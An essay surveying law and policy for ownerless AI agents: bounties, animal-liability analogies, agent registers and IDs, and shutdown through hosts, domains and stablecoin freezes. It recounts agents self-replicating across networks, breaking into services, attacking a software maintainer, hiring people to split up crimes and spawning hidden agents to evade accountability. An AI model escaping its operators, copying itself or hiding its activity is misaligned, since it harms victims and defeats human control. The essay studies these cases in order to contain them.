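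Fagan would apply the same rule to a malicious agent, since the server's owner can turn off the machine. But the agent may have broken in, as the PlugX worm did. If it were running undetected on a dentist's office computer, the rule would make the dentist the owner of the agent that had hacked the practice. It is reasonable to expect the dentist to disconnect the computer after learning about the agent, but not to pay for harm the agent caused before then.

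For an agent on a shared cloud service, Fagan prefers first possession, under which the first person to gain control of the agent becomes its owner. A cloud host such as Amazon has no more reason than anyone else to improve an agent that happens to be on its servers. A specialist who decrypts the agent can sell it to someone who will use it better, so Fagan thinks finding an owner quickly matters more than finding the best one.

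Fagan also argues that this rule need not discourage people from building agents, because people who lose things by accident generally didn't expect to. Suppose an agent costs $91 to build and would be worth $100. A developer who expected a 10% chance of losing it would value it at only $90 and would not build it, but a developer who didn't expect to lose it would build it anyway. This argument is weaker once the rule is well known, because developers would then take the risk into account. They might respond by keeping better track of their agents, which would be a benefit.

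A more serious difficulty is that an untraceable agent may still have an owner. If the owner has died, the agent belongs to the estate, and if it belonged to an English company that has dissolved, it now belongs to the Crown. Other owners may stay anonymous for privacy. Courts generally require evidence that an owner meant to abandon something before they treat it as abandoned, and a stranger cannot tell an abandoned agent from one whose owner is anonymous. A first-possession rule would need to require public notice and a waiting period, because otherwise thieves could claim they thought the agent was abandoned.

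### What a bounty would have to pay

Some agents would cost more to capture than they are worth. The government could declare itself the owner of all of them, but Fagan points out that it would not control an agent until somebody captured it. The declaration would also, he says, remove any reason for others to try. He suggests that governments or charities offer bounties for capturing them. The government could compete too, and if it captured an agent first, it would not have to pay the bounty.

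Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent would cost $50,000 to capture, would be worth $20,000 to its captor, and will do $200,000 of harm if nobody captures it. Without a bounty, the captor would lose $30,000, so the bounty has to be more than that. The government should be willing to pay up to $200,000, because the capture would prevent that much harm.

Within that range, a smaller bounty is better. With a bounty of $31,000, one hunter can expect a profit of $1,000, and a second hunter with an equal chance of winning would make the attempt unprofitable for both. Society gains the harm avoided plus the agent's value, minus the cost of capture, for a total of $170,000. With a bounty of $200,000, the total prize is $220,000. Four hunters could each spend $50,000 for a one-in-four chance at it and still expect to make $5,000. Together they would spend $200,000, reducing society's gain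 to $20,000.

Fagan recognises this kind of duplicated effort as the main drawback of first possession. He notes that it is less of a problem when the hunters know who is fastest, because the others don't bother to compete.

### Fake escapes, illegal captures and unwanted agents

A bounty can also encourage people to create the thing it is meant to remove. In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi paid residents for each rat they killed and accepted the tail as proof. Officials later saw live rats without tails and discovered that people were breeding rats for the money.

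A bounty on ownerless agents would be easier to exploit than a bounty on rats, which people can breed to collect the reward. Someone who released an agent and secretly kept its key could recapture it for almost nothing. If the agent cost $1,000 to build, a $31,000 bounty would bring a profit of $30,000. Paying more for more dangerous agents would make this worse, because the releaser would earn more by letting the agent do more damage first. The government could refuse to pay anyone who had been connected with the agent, but the releaser could send a friend to collect. Paying only for agents that were already running when the bounty began would be safer, but it wouldn't address later ones.

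Copies cause a similar problem. If the government pays for each copy of an agent, a hunter who finds a way to capture them has a reason to let them multiply first. If the government pays only for the last copy, nobody may be able to prove which one that is.

Capture may also be illegal. Strong encryption can be too expensive to break, so a hunter would often have to steal a password or exploit a flaw in the agent's software. Fagan notes that American law prohibits hacking access credentials and says that legislators could change this. Congress considered bills in 2017 and 2019 that would have let victims of hacking break into their attackers' computers in some circumstances, but did not pass them. An American exception would not protect a hunter who broke into a server in Frankfurt, or compensate the owner of an agent taken by mistake.

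The cloud company could often suspend the agent's account, which would stop the agent more cheaply and without breaking the law. Fagan accepts that a host is a more suitable owner if it can easily isolate or delete a malicious agent. Ordinary cloud companies can usually do this once they know which account to suspend, so his exception could cover many of the agents for which he proposes bounties. A smaller reward for identifying the account might then be enough.

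Finally, a harmful agent may come with debts. Suppose the captor in the example also had to pay $60,000 to people the agent had already harmed. The minimum bounty would rise from $30,000 to $90,000. With $180,000 of past claims, it would be $210,000, more than the harm the capture would prevent. If the captor did not have to pay for past harm, hunters would be more willing to take the agent, but its earlier victims would be no better off, so a new owner mainly helps people the agent might harm later.

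### Who answers for an escaped animal

First possession is best known from disputes over hunting. In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), Post was chasing a fox with his hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. A New York court ruled for Pierson, because chasing an animal was not enough to own it. Fagan suggests that close pursuit might be enough to own an AI agent. Otherwise a researcher could spend months tracking an agent and lose it to somebody who guessed its password just before the researcher gained control of it.

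The owner of a wild animal can also lose ownership if it escapes. In *Mullett v. Bradley* (1898), another New York court held that a man no longer owned his escaped sea lion, which a fisherman had caught about two weeks after it got away. Fagan infers that an agent would probably count as ownerless again if recovering it took a long time.

Liability for an animal can outlast ownership of it. Under Britain's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is strictly liable for the damage it does. If it escapes and nobody owns or possesses it any longer, the last keeper remains its keeper until someone else becomes one. A person who takes in an animal only to prevent damage or to return it does not become its keeper.

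*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes a law for AI agents based on this Act. A user who knew that an agent was dangerous and lost control of it would be responsible for the resulting harm, whatever their intent. The paper identifies a weakness in the proposal, since users may not know that their agent is dangerous if agents misbehave randomly and rarely.

The Animals Act handles this by dividing animals into two groups. The keeper of a tiger is liable even if they know nothing about that particular tiger, while the keeper of a dog is generally liable only for dangerous characteristics they knew about. Legislators would have to decide which kinds of agent to treat like tigers. An agent that can spend money and copy itself seems a better candidate for that treatment than one that sorts email.

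These rules would fit well with bounties. The person who released an agent would stay liable until a captor took it over, and someone who captured it only to shut it down would not become liable for it. American law is less helpful, because it has traditionally excused the keeper of a native wild animal once the animal has escaped and returned to its natural state. A keeper in Vermont might be excused for letting a fox escape, but not a lion. Lawyers could argue about whether the internet is an agent's natural habitat, a question the British rule avoids.

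Even the British rule requires an identifiable keeper. Hu and Fangting point out that free-ranging cats kill an estimated 1.3 to 4.0 billion birds a year in the United States, and nobody can trace most feral cats to a household. The cats do this damage because they hunt well, and an ownerless agent could also do harm by being good at its job. Hu and Fangting expect markets to develop in which people capture such agents for bounties. They also expect some agents to attract defenders, much as Americans protect wild mustangs but exterminate feral pigs.

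### The Harvard canine framework

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, have developed a broader comparison between agents and animals. They sort AI systems by risk and by whether anyone can be held accountable for them, according to Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026). Weinstock gives more examples in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

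| Class | Risk | Does anyone answer for it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | A New York City chatbot that told businesses they could take a cut of workers' tips |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A system that helps a hospital decide which emergency patients to treat first |
| Fox | Low | No | A free model that thousands of developers have copied and modified |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties someone's crypto wallet and has no clear owner |

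One analogy compares AI agents to animals. A "Pomeranian" has an owner who fixes its mistakes and compensates anyone it harms. A "pit bull" needs closer regulation, but it also has an owner who can pay. A "fox" has no owner, and society mostly tolerates it, although Farrar notes that someone who deliberately shared a malicious model could still be liable. Weinstock also describes a "stray dog", an agent that somebody set running and forgot.

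The framework is useful because it separates how dangerous an agent is from whether it has an owner, two questions that people often confuse. A military system can be extremely dangerous and still have an obvious owner, and a nearly harmless agent may have none. An agent can also move from one class to another. Weinstock says that giving an agent access to money makes it much more dangerous, so a fox that gets a lot of money could become a wolf.

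However, the framework's best-known examples of ownerless agents had owners. In the Harvard Gazette interview, Weinstock classes the agent that attacked the Matplotlib maintainer as a fox, saying it had no owner and nobody could control it. But it had an anonymous operator, who later shut it down. Farrar presents the agents that broke into Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario, but they belonged to OpenAI. Fung (2026), in *AI dog collars*, doubts that such agents are beyond human control, since their developers could choose to restrain them.

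One problem is that Weinstock uses "domesticity" to mean both whether an agent has a responsible party and how well people can control it. OpenAI lost control of its agents but remained responsible for them, so they were more like escaped pit bulls than wolves. Calling them wolves could help a company argue that it should not have to pay.

### What to do with the wolves

The Harvard group would rather tame ownerless agents than exterminate them. Medieval England tried to exterminate its wolves, and in 1281 Edward I ordered Peter Corbet to destroy those in several western counties. Weinstock tells the story that wolves became dogs by waiting at the edge of the village and behaving well enough for people to feed them. He wants the law to give agents a similar reason to cooperate.

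Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and his co-authors set out a more detailed plan in *Charter of the AI Forest*. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), an agent with an owner would wear a "digital collar" that identifies its responsible party and describes its capabilities. An agent without an identifiable owner could form a kind of corporation. To use the open network, it would need assets or insurance to pay for any harm it did. Boddy and his colleagues believe such agents might choose to incorporate to get access.

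Websites would do much of the enforcement. In Weinstock's examples, a bank could turn away any agent without a collar, and a shop could let such agents browse but not buy.

The plan takes its name from the Charter of the Forest, which Henry III's government issued in 1217. The charter regulated the practice of cutting three claws from the forefoot of dogs living in the royal forests, and set a three-shilling fine for owners who had not done it. This was meant to protect the king's deer rather than people. The modern equivalent would be to limit what an agent can do, for example by capping its spending, which would work even if nobody could identify the owner.

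Fagan looks for a person to take over an ownerless agent, while the Harvard group proposes incorporating the agent so that it can answer for itself. The Harvard plan is better suited to an agent that nobody can capture, but it depends much more on the agent's cooperation.

In mid-2026 President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed a version of this idea, letting AI agents own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them, according to Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), which introduces an article by Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an agent has no money to lose and no body to imprison. The Harvard group's requirement for assets or insurance answers his objection about money, up to the amount the agent or its insurer can pay.

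Shruti Rajagopalan, of George Mason University's Mercatus Center, makes a deeper objection in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). The law has given legal personality to many non-human things, including Roman associations, Hindu idols and rivers, but for two thousand years these have acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An agent that incorporated itself would have legal personality without such an officeholder. This objection would be much weaker if each incorporated agent had to have a human director, but finding someone willing to serve could be as hard as finding a new owner.

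Fagan raises a practical problem with treating agents as legal persons. An agent could secretly create untraceable agents to do its risky or untaxed work and send it the money. Under the Harvard plan, the incorporated agent would have insurance and a clean record while the hidden agents caused the harm.

Incorporation would appeal most to agents that need banks, shops and ordinary customers. An agent that supported itself by theft, or ran on other people's machines as PlugX did, would gain little from it. For such agents, the plan relies on websites turning them away, which works only if they can't get in with a stolen or forged collar.

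## Can every agent be tied to a responsible person in advance?

The digital collar is one way to settle who is responsible for an agent before it acts. The strictest approach would bar an agent from opening an account, renting a server or making a payment until a person or company had accepted responsibility for it. States already treat cars this way. A number plate helps the police find the owner after an accident, though it does not prevent the accident.

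### How an agent identifier works

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the basic design. An ID contains a unique string of characters, called the identifier, and information about the agent, such as which company runs it and what incidents it has caused. Each ID belongs to a single running copy of an agent, called an instance. Naming the model would not be enough, because many people use the same model for different purposes. Similarly, finding the maintenance history of a particular Boeing 747 requires its tail number.

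Suppose a shopkeeper has an agent that pays her suppliers. An ID could work in four steps.

1. The company that runs the agent checks who the shopkeeper is, creates an ID for her agent, and signs it with a secret digital key.
2. The agent sends the ID to her bank with each payment request.
3. The bank uses the company's public key to check the signature. It also checks that the ID belongs to the agent that sent it, and that nobody has cancelled it.
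4. If the agent starts paying the wrong people, the company cancels the ID. The bank's next check fails, and it refuses the payment.

An attacker could try to alter an ID on its way to the bank, invent one in the company's name, or copy a genuine one onto a different agent. Ordinary web encryption protects against alteration, and the company's signature protects against invented IDs. Copying is harder to stop, because the bank needs proof that this particular message came from the shopkeeper's agent. Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing from standards that attach signed records of origin to photographs and other content. None of this helps if the company itself is dishonest, since it could sign false IDs.

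IDs could also link an agent to any agents it starts. If an agent started a hundred others to run an influence campaign, each new ID could refer to the original agent's ID, so investigators who caught one of the new agents could trace it to the original.

The bank does not have to learn the name of the person behind an agent, because a trusted intermediary could hold it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest this in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, where they call the link between an agent and a person or company "identity binding". They also point out that IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. A bank that checked IDs would achieve little if its competitors did not.

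The 2024 paper recommends only limited trials of IDs, mainly where agents make payments or contact people. A payment service might slow down agents without IDs, but Chan and colleagues say it should still let them in. Later proposals are much stricter.

### The AULA proposal for registered agents

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that existing technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which every agent would have an entry in an independent register, attached to an identified person or company. That person or company would write the limits of the agent's authority into contracts that software can read. Before each act, a program called a legal interlock would check the act against the contract and allow it,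 block it or refer it to someone else.

The shopkeeper's contract might allow payments of up to $500 to eight named suppliers. If the agent tried to pay one of them $600, the interlock would block the payment or refer it to her. If the agent created a helper, the helper would need its own entry and could not have more authority than its creator. Cancelling the first agent's authority would cancel the helper's too. The public register would not show the shopkeeper's name, but the registrar would know it and could disclose it when the law required.

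If agents had to register before they could transact, an agent without a clear owner could not register, and participating businesses would refuse to deal with it. Blycha and colleagues conclude that the question of who answers for such an agent would then not arise, because the agent could not enter the lawful economy.

That conclusion holds only for agents that need to deal with participating businesses. The agent in the earlier example that spoiled $50,000 worth of food did not need to do business with the warehouse. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the system would restrain a copy of an open model running on outside hardware only where a participating business turned it away. They are still simulating how much harm AULA would prevent. They also invite governments to confidential commercial discussions about building it, so they have an interest in its adoption.

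### Which human, and which AI?

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's *How to Count AIs* opens with a story set in 2030, in which someone asks an AI agent to speed up their home internet. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends cheap open models to inspect nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of the agents has connected the house to a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent listed in the logs.

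Investigators then need to find out which human was behind the act, which the article calls "thin" identity, and which AI did it, which it calls "thick" identity. Thick identity is much harder to establish because agents have no bodies to count. The 17 copies might share one goal and act as a single agent, or different instructions might have given them different goals.

The victim of an untethered agent lacks thin identity, a link from the agent to a responsible person. Thick identity, which picks out the agent itself, matters if the law is to influence agents directly by taking property from the one that misbehaved. Arbel and colleagues consider thick identity more urgent, because even a careful owner cannot foresee or monitor everything an agent does. They compare a legal system that punishes only owners to one that could hold Walmart liable for an employee's killing spree but could not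 punish the employee.

For somebody who has lost money, I'd reverse that order, because a known owner with insurance can pay for the damage even if nobody works out which of the 17 copies caused it.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both problems with an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company with its own legal personality that would be run by AIs and owned by identifiable humans. LoPucki's warning was about software-run companies with no human controller and secret ownership, but an A-corp would have to disclose its owners.

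The owner would give a digital key to an AI manager, which could issue more limited keys to other agents. One agent might be able to read emails but not send money, while another could spend up to $100. A bank or shop would check each key against a national register, which should take a fraction of a second. Anything an agent did with a valid key would count as the A-corp's act, so the A-corp could not blame a rogue agent.

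According to the article, A-corps would address the thick identity problem by sorting agents into coherent groups, without anyone having to look inside the agents. If an AI manager gave broad spending powers to an agent with different goals, that agent would soon spend the A-corp's money on those goals. Managers would therefore be careful about sharing keys, and A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money.

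This is a prediction from economic theory, and no A-corp exists to test it on. Human companies can survive for decades with managers who have conflicting goals. The argument also assumes that AIs plan around money, as does the case for deterring agents by seizing their property.

Owners would normally lose no more than they invested. Courts could go further if an owner had given the A-corp too little capital, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud. A developer could still take out the profits and leave little in the A-corp, as with any company. The A-corp proposal favours limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps, but it leaves open unlimited liability if experience shows a need for it.

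Ohio's pending bill would rule out the whole arrangement, because it would bar AIs from managing companies.

### When an A-corp's owner dies

An A-corp would continue after its owner died. Ownership would pass to the estate and then to the heirs under the ordinary rules for company shares, while the AI manager kept its key and carried on trading.

This would have helped the warehouse in the Minnesota example, because it could have sued the A-corp itself in 2030, regardless of the deadlines for claims against the dead woman's estate. But if the A-corp owned only $5,000, the warehouse would have recovered a tenth of its loss, unless a court had grounds to hold the owner liable as well.

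Supervision is a harder problem than finding a defendant. Under the proposal, a change of ownership takes effect only when somebody records it publicly. If the woman's executor never learned of the A-corp, the register would still list her as the owner, and no living person might be supervising the AI manager. Requiring a living owner to renew the registration each year would reveal the problem without making an heir mandatory.

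AULA is instead designed to stop an agent that has lost its owner. According to Blycha and colleagues, such an agent loses its authority when its credential expires or when it has gone too long without checking in. As with any expiry date, these limits would reveal an owner's death only if a human had to check in and renew the credential.

The two approaches could work together. The agent's authority to trade would lapse after the owner's death, but the A-corp would still exist as a defendant, with whatever money it had left.

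### Binding rules and voluntary guidance

Governments have begun to work on agent identity, but most of what they have published is guidance.

| Measure | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, disclosure duty | Binding since August 2026 | AI systems that deal directly with people must make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious |
| EU AI Act, public database | Binding, but not before December 2027 | Providers of listed high-risk systems must register themselves and their systems |
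| California's bot law | Binding since 2019 | Nobody may use a bot to mislead Californians about its being a bot in order to sell them something or influence their vote |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary, January 2026 | Organisations should give each agent its own identity and link it to a person, a department or a supervising agent |
| Work on agent identity by NIST, the US standards agency | Voluntary, from February 2026 | Organisations should be able to apply existing identity and permission standards to their agents |
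| US identity checks for cloud customers | Proposed in January 2024 | Cloud companies would have to verify the identities of foreign customers |

Under the disclosure rules, people learn that they are dealing with a machine, but not who runs it. The EU database will list the provider of a high-risk system, but not every agent built with it. Blycha and colleagues note that most agents probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

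Member states are also due to offer their residents digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. A wallet could help someone prove that they are responsible for an agent, but it is designed to identify people and companies. Blycha and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that no national digital identity system yet verifies AI agents. They cite an Australian government report from August, which found that nobody has the authority to issue and revoke identities across an open population of agents.

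Technical standards are further along. Companies can already give their own agents logins and permissions. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules, set up a group to develop a way for automated visitors to sign their requests to websites. A signature might prove which company's service a visitor came from without showing which customer sent it.

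Voluntary guidance can still have legal effects. A court deciding whether someone was negligent may ask what careful people in their position normally do. If most businesses linked each agent to a named employee, a company that did not would find its conduct harder to defend.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

Every agent needs a computer to run on, so hosting providers are an obvious place to check identities. Banks already must verify their customers' identities under "know your customer" rules. The US Department of Commerce proposed similar rules for cloud computing in January 2024.

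The proposal would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records of details such as names, addresses, payment information and IP addresses. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Industry groups objected to the cost and warned that customers would move to foreign competitors.

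The department had not finalised the rule when President Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order that provided the legal basis for requiring reports on AI training. He left in place a 2021 order, signed on the last full day of his first term, that told the department to require identity checks, so the checks still had a legal basis.

Even a finished rule would have left large gaps. It covered foreign customers, so it would have missed an American who set up an agent anonymously. It was also designed with hackers who rent American servers in mind, and would have been hard to apply to online marketplaces for spare computing power. Knowing who rents a server also does not reveal which agents run on it, particularly if the customer is a company that rents it out to others.

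The checks would still help with the most common kind of agent, one that runs on a large commercial cloud. A host that had verified its customer could tell a court who had started the agent, even if that person had disappeared.

### Release, disappearance and borders

Registration works best for agents whose creators have disappeared, because most people who die or forget about an agent never meant to hide. They would have registered it, and a victim could use the register to start looking for the person responsible.

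Registration is weaker against deliberate release. The makers of the agent tee_hee_he announced themselves, so a register would have added little. The anonymous operator in the Matplotlib case is a better test. If GitHub had required agents to show registered IDs, and the operator had complied, Shambaugh could have asked a court for one name instead of piecing together records from several companies. But an operator who had deliberately spread their use across several model companies might not have complied, and openly available models would run just as well without an ID.

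Registration would identify an agent's creator, but a victim may already know who that is and still be unable to collect if the creator is in another country. European regulators have always known who Clearview is, and it still has not paid their fines. Similarly, every merchant ship has a flag and a registered owner, but many owners register their ships in countries such as Liberia and Panama, and the owner may be a company with no assets besides the ship.

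Arbel and colleagues expect large economies to deal with this by controlling access to their markets and computing power. These economies would let a foreign A-corp trade if its home register met minimum standards. The standards would need to secure compensation as well as identify owners, for example by requiring insurance that victims could claim in their own country. Otherwise a haven could accurately register owners whom nobody could force to pay.

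### Passing as a person

An agent can also avoid registration by claiming to be human. Arbel and colleagues would require agents to show credentials while leaving the rules for people unchanged, so that someone buying shoes online would face no new checks. An unregistered agent could then buy the shoes too, as long as it didn't disclose that it was an agent.

Websites usually try to block bots with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people can solve and machines supposedly cannot. Chan and colleagues recognise that better AI may make these puzzles useless. They also note that websites could encourage agents to identify themselves by letting them skip the puzzle if they show an ID. This would appeal to honest agents, but an agent that could solve the puzzle would not need to show an ID.

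Websites could instead ask every visitor to prove they are human, which would extend a rule meant for agents to everybody. Some systems aim to provide this proof without revealing a name, by confirming only that a unique person holds a credential. But that person could lend the credential to an agent, just as people now share passwords.

### People who sign for a fee

An agent that needs a human owner might be able to hire someone to act as one. Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes how agents with access to a payment card can recruit workers through freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork. Another site, RentAHuman, is designed for agents to hire people. In one listing, an agent asked for someone to bring a Pepsi to a man outside a Barcelona club on 13 February 2026. Some users have called the site a scam, and Krook treats it mainly as proof that such a service is possible.

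Krook worries that an agent could divide a robbery or a fraud into small jobs and give each to a worker who did not know the plan. The workers might lack criminal intent, and the law does not recognise an AI as capable of forming it. If the person who set up the agent was anonymous or had asked for something lawful, there might be nobody to convict. Krook would make both users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge.

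A developer could easily pay someone else to register as an agent's owner. Suppose a student accepts $300 to do this, and the agent then causes a $50,000 loss. The register has worked as designed, because it lists a real person with a genuine passport, but the student has only $1,000 in the bank to compensate the victim. Criminals already pay people to lend them bank accounts, despite the banks' identity checks.

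Strict liability for whoever signs would discourage some people, but not those who had little to lose or did not understand the form. A register could flag a student who owned 400 agents, but requiring financial backing would probably do more. Blycha and colleagues summarise a plan by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for three levels of registration. The highest would include a surety bond, a company's promise to pay if the owner does not. That company would have its own reasons to ask who really controlled the agent. The cost would also deter some honest hobbyists, so a bond makes most sense for agents that handle other people's money.

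### The price in privacy

A register of agents would also record what people do with them. If the shopkeeper's agent used the same ID everywhere, her bank, doctor and bookshop could combine their records. Chan and colleagues warn that a company that knows a user's identity may pass it on, deliberately or by accident, and that a data breach could expose IDs to the public. They think attaching a user's identity to an ID may be appropriate only where the stakes are high, as when an agent deals with critical infrastructure.

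Arbel and colleagues compare their solution to a credit card. A shop can see that the card is valid, but only the bank knows the holder's name, which it discloses if the law requires. This limits what shops learn, but it leaves a central record that hackers could steal or a government could abuse. A dissident, for example, would have good reason not to trust a registrar in their own country.

South Korea's attempt to identify people online suggests some of the risks. From 2007 it required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post comments. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two popular sites run by one company. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012. It found no evidence that the rule had meaningfully reduced illegal posts and noted that users had moved to foreign sites. Agents could move to foreign sites more easily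 than people.

### Could exclusion from mainstream services be enough?

Supporters of registration can accept all of this and reply that registration doesn't have to catch every agent. An unregistered agent still needs computing power and money. Arbel and colleagues compare a stolen copy of a model to DNA in a test tube, because the copy does nothing until somebody runs it. A company selling computing power would prefer registered customers because it could sue them.

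Exclusion might begin without a new law. Most websites adopted encrypted connections without a central authority forcing them to, partly because browsers pushed for the change. Blycha and colleagues report that some banks have already begun blocking other companies' agents from customer accounts because the banks can't tell what the customer has authorised.

Arbel and colleagues think that voluntary checks would fall short. An agent can harm people who never dealt with it and so had no chance to ask for its credentials. Some businesses would also prefer not to know who their customers are, or would profit from serving anonymous ones. Arbel and colleagues would therefore eventually make registration compulsory, and businesses that failed to check an agent's registration could share liability for the harm it caused. A host that carelessly rented a server to an unregistered agent might then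 have to pay the agent's victims, which would give hosts a strong reason to check.

Even partial exclusion could hurt an agent that was barely breaking even. The blogging agent described earlier earned about $200 a week and cost roughly $168 a week to run. If the only hosts that would take it charged 20% more, its costs would rise to about $202 and it would slowly go bankrupt. An agent with savings could last much longer. The surviving Spore.fun agent's $114,000 would cover six and a half years at $2 an hour, double the price in that example.

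ID checks would hardly affect agents that steal what they need, as PlugX did. According to Blycha and colleagues, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that an openly available model had copied itself to every machine on an eight-machine network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into, so the result is weak evidence about well-defended networks, but an agent that spreads this way does not have to show a host any ID.

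Exclusion is therefore most likely to work on agents that depend on ordinary commerce, which probably include most of those whose owners have died or lost interest. It would also shut out harmless agents, such as a hobbyist's unregistered program, along with fraudulent ones. Starting with banks and cryptocurrency exchanges would limit that harm. Many of them already have to identify their customers, and an agent that could not use them would find it much harder to spend what it had earned or stolen.

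## If nobody can be held to account, who stops the agent and who pays the victim?

Some agents will never be registered, and some registered owners will die with no money. Victims will still need someone to stop the agent and pay for the damage, but the same party may not do both. A cloud company can switch off an agent without owing its victims anything, and an insurance fund can pay the victims while the agent keeps running.

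### Cutting off the model and the server

An agent that buys access to a model can do little once the model company closes its account. The company does not need a court order, because its terms of service let it close accounts that break its rules. Finding the accounts takes longer. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state were using its Claude models to attack about 30 organisations. It spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. If an agent runs on a downloaded model, there is no provider that could cut off its access.

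The host can turn off the machine no matter which model the agent uses, and it usually has the same contractual right. In January 2021 Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice that it would stop hosting the site, because Parler had left up posts that encouraged violence. A federal judge refused to make Amazon restore it. Parler was back online with another host about five weeks later. An agent that already had a copy elsewhere might not go offline at all.

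A court can also compel a reluctant host. Under the All Writs Act of 1789, American federal courts can order a bystander to help carry out their other orders. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a phone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled, partly because helping took little effort. Turning off a server also takes little effort, but the judge must have power over the host, and somebody must work out which customer's server to turn off.

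In the EU, hosts have a reason to act even without a court order. Under the Digital Services Act, a host that learns it is storing something illegal and does not act promptly can become liable for it. A victim can therefore get a host to act by sending a well-documented complaint. The rule also gives hosts a reason to remove lawful customers who attract complaints.

### Taking away web addresses

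Companies that register web addresses can suspend them, and since April 2024 their contracts with ICANN, the body that coordinates the address system, have required prompt action against phishing and malware. Courts can also order suspensions, even if nobody knows who the defendant is. In February 2010 Microsoft sued 27 unnamed people over Waledac, a network of infected computers that sent spam. A judge in Virginia ordered Verisign, which runs the .com registry, to cut off 277 addresses the network used. Microsoft said that most of the infected computers lost contact with their controllers within three days.

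Microsoft had a harder time with Trickbot, another criminal network, in October 2020. Microsoft and its partners identified 69 important servers and disabled 62. Trickbot's operators brought 59 more online, and Microsoft disabled 58 of those. By 18 October it had disabled 120 of 128 servers, or 94%, yet Trickbot was infecting new computers again the following year. This is the race between copying and removal that Qu and colleagues describe, except that people were starting Trickbot's replacement servers.

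Suspending web addresses works only on agents that depend on them. An agent that sends invoices from an ordinary email account may not have its own web address, so the email company would have to act.

### Freezing digital dollars

A payment company such as Stripe can close an agent's account, but Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a crypto wallet at the level of the blockchain. Whether the agent's money can be frozen depends more on what the wallet contains. Many people use stablecoins, digital coins that a company issues and promises to exchange for dollars. The issuer can stop any address from moving them without the wallet's key, so it can freeze an agent's stablecoins even if the only key is inside a secure enclave.

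The largest demonstration came on 29 October 2026, when thieves took about $6.36 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, most of it within about 20 minutes. Investigators blame North Korea. *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that the stablecoin issuer Tether froze $971 million of its coins 37 minutes after the main theft, and that its competitor Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) gives higher final totals, more than $1.5 billion for Tether and $1.1 billion for Circle, and reports that the two companies' main coins make up 86% of all stablecoins in circulation.

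TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* puts the amount frozen at about $2.7 billion, or 42% of the theft. *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (Martin, 2026) gives Binance's early estimate of around $3 billion. The thieves still had about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which nobody could freeze because those currencies have no issuer.

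Binance is a huge company that noticed the theft immediately and knew whom to call. The owner of a warehouse full of spoiled food would probably take longer to find the right wallet and persuade an issuer to act, while an agent can move its money in minutes.

American law will soon require stablecoin issuers to use this power when lawfully ordered to. Under the U.S. Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025), exchanges may not offer a foreign company's stablecoin in the United States unless the company can and will obey lawful orders to freeze, seize or destroy its coins. Such an order must come from a court or agency acting under federal law, identify the coins or accounts "with reasonable particularity", and be open to review. WilmerHale's *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act's Requirements* (2026) describes similar duties for issuers based in the United States. The Act takes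 effect on 18 January 2027, but regulators had not finished the rules on sanctions and money laundering when *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) appeared in October.

A state court judgment in an ordinary negligence case may not be the kind of order the Act describes. The victim would then need the issuer's cooperation, or a state court with power over the issuer. If an order does apply, the issuer can destroy the frozen coins and create replacements for the victim, so stablecoins are among the few assets a court could recover from a sealed wallet.

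The Act's definition of service providers excludes people who run or maintain a blockchain, and ordering them to stop a program would be difficult anyway. In 2016 somebody drained more than $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum. Most of the network agreed to switch to a new version of the blockchain that let investors recover the money, but a minority refused and kept the old version running. Hu and Fangting expect control over abandoned agents to shift to the edges of such networks, where issuers can freeze coins and websites can drop services. They compare this to quarantining an invasive species that nobody can exterminate. They add that a program that stops because its blockchain wallet is empty can start again if anybody sends it money.

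### When a shutdown hurts the wrong people

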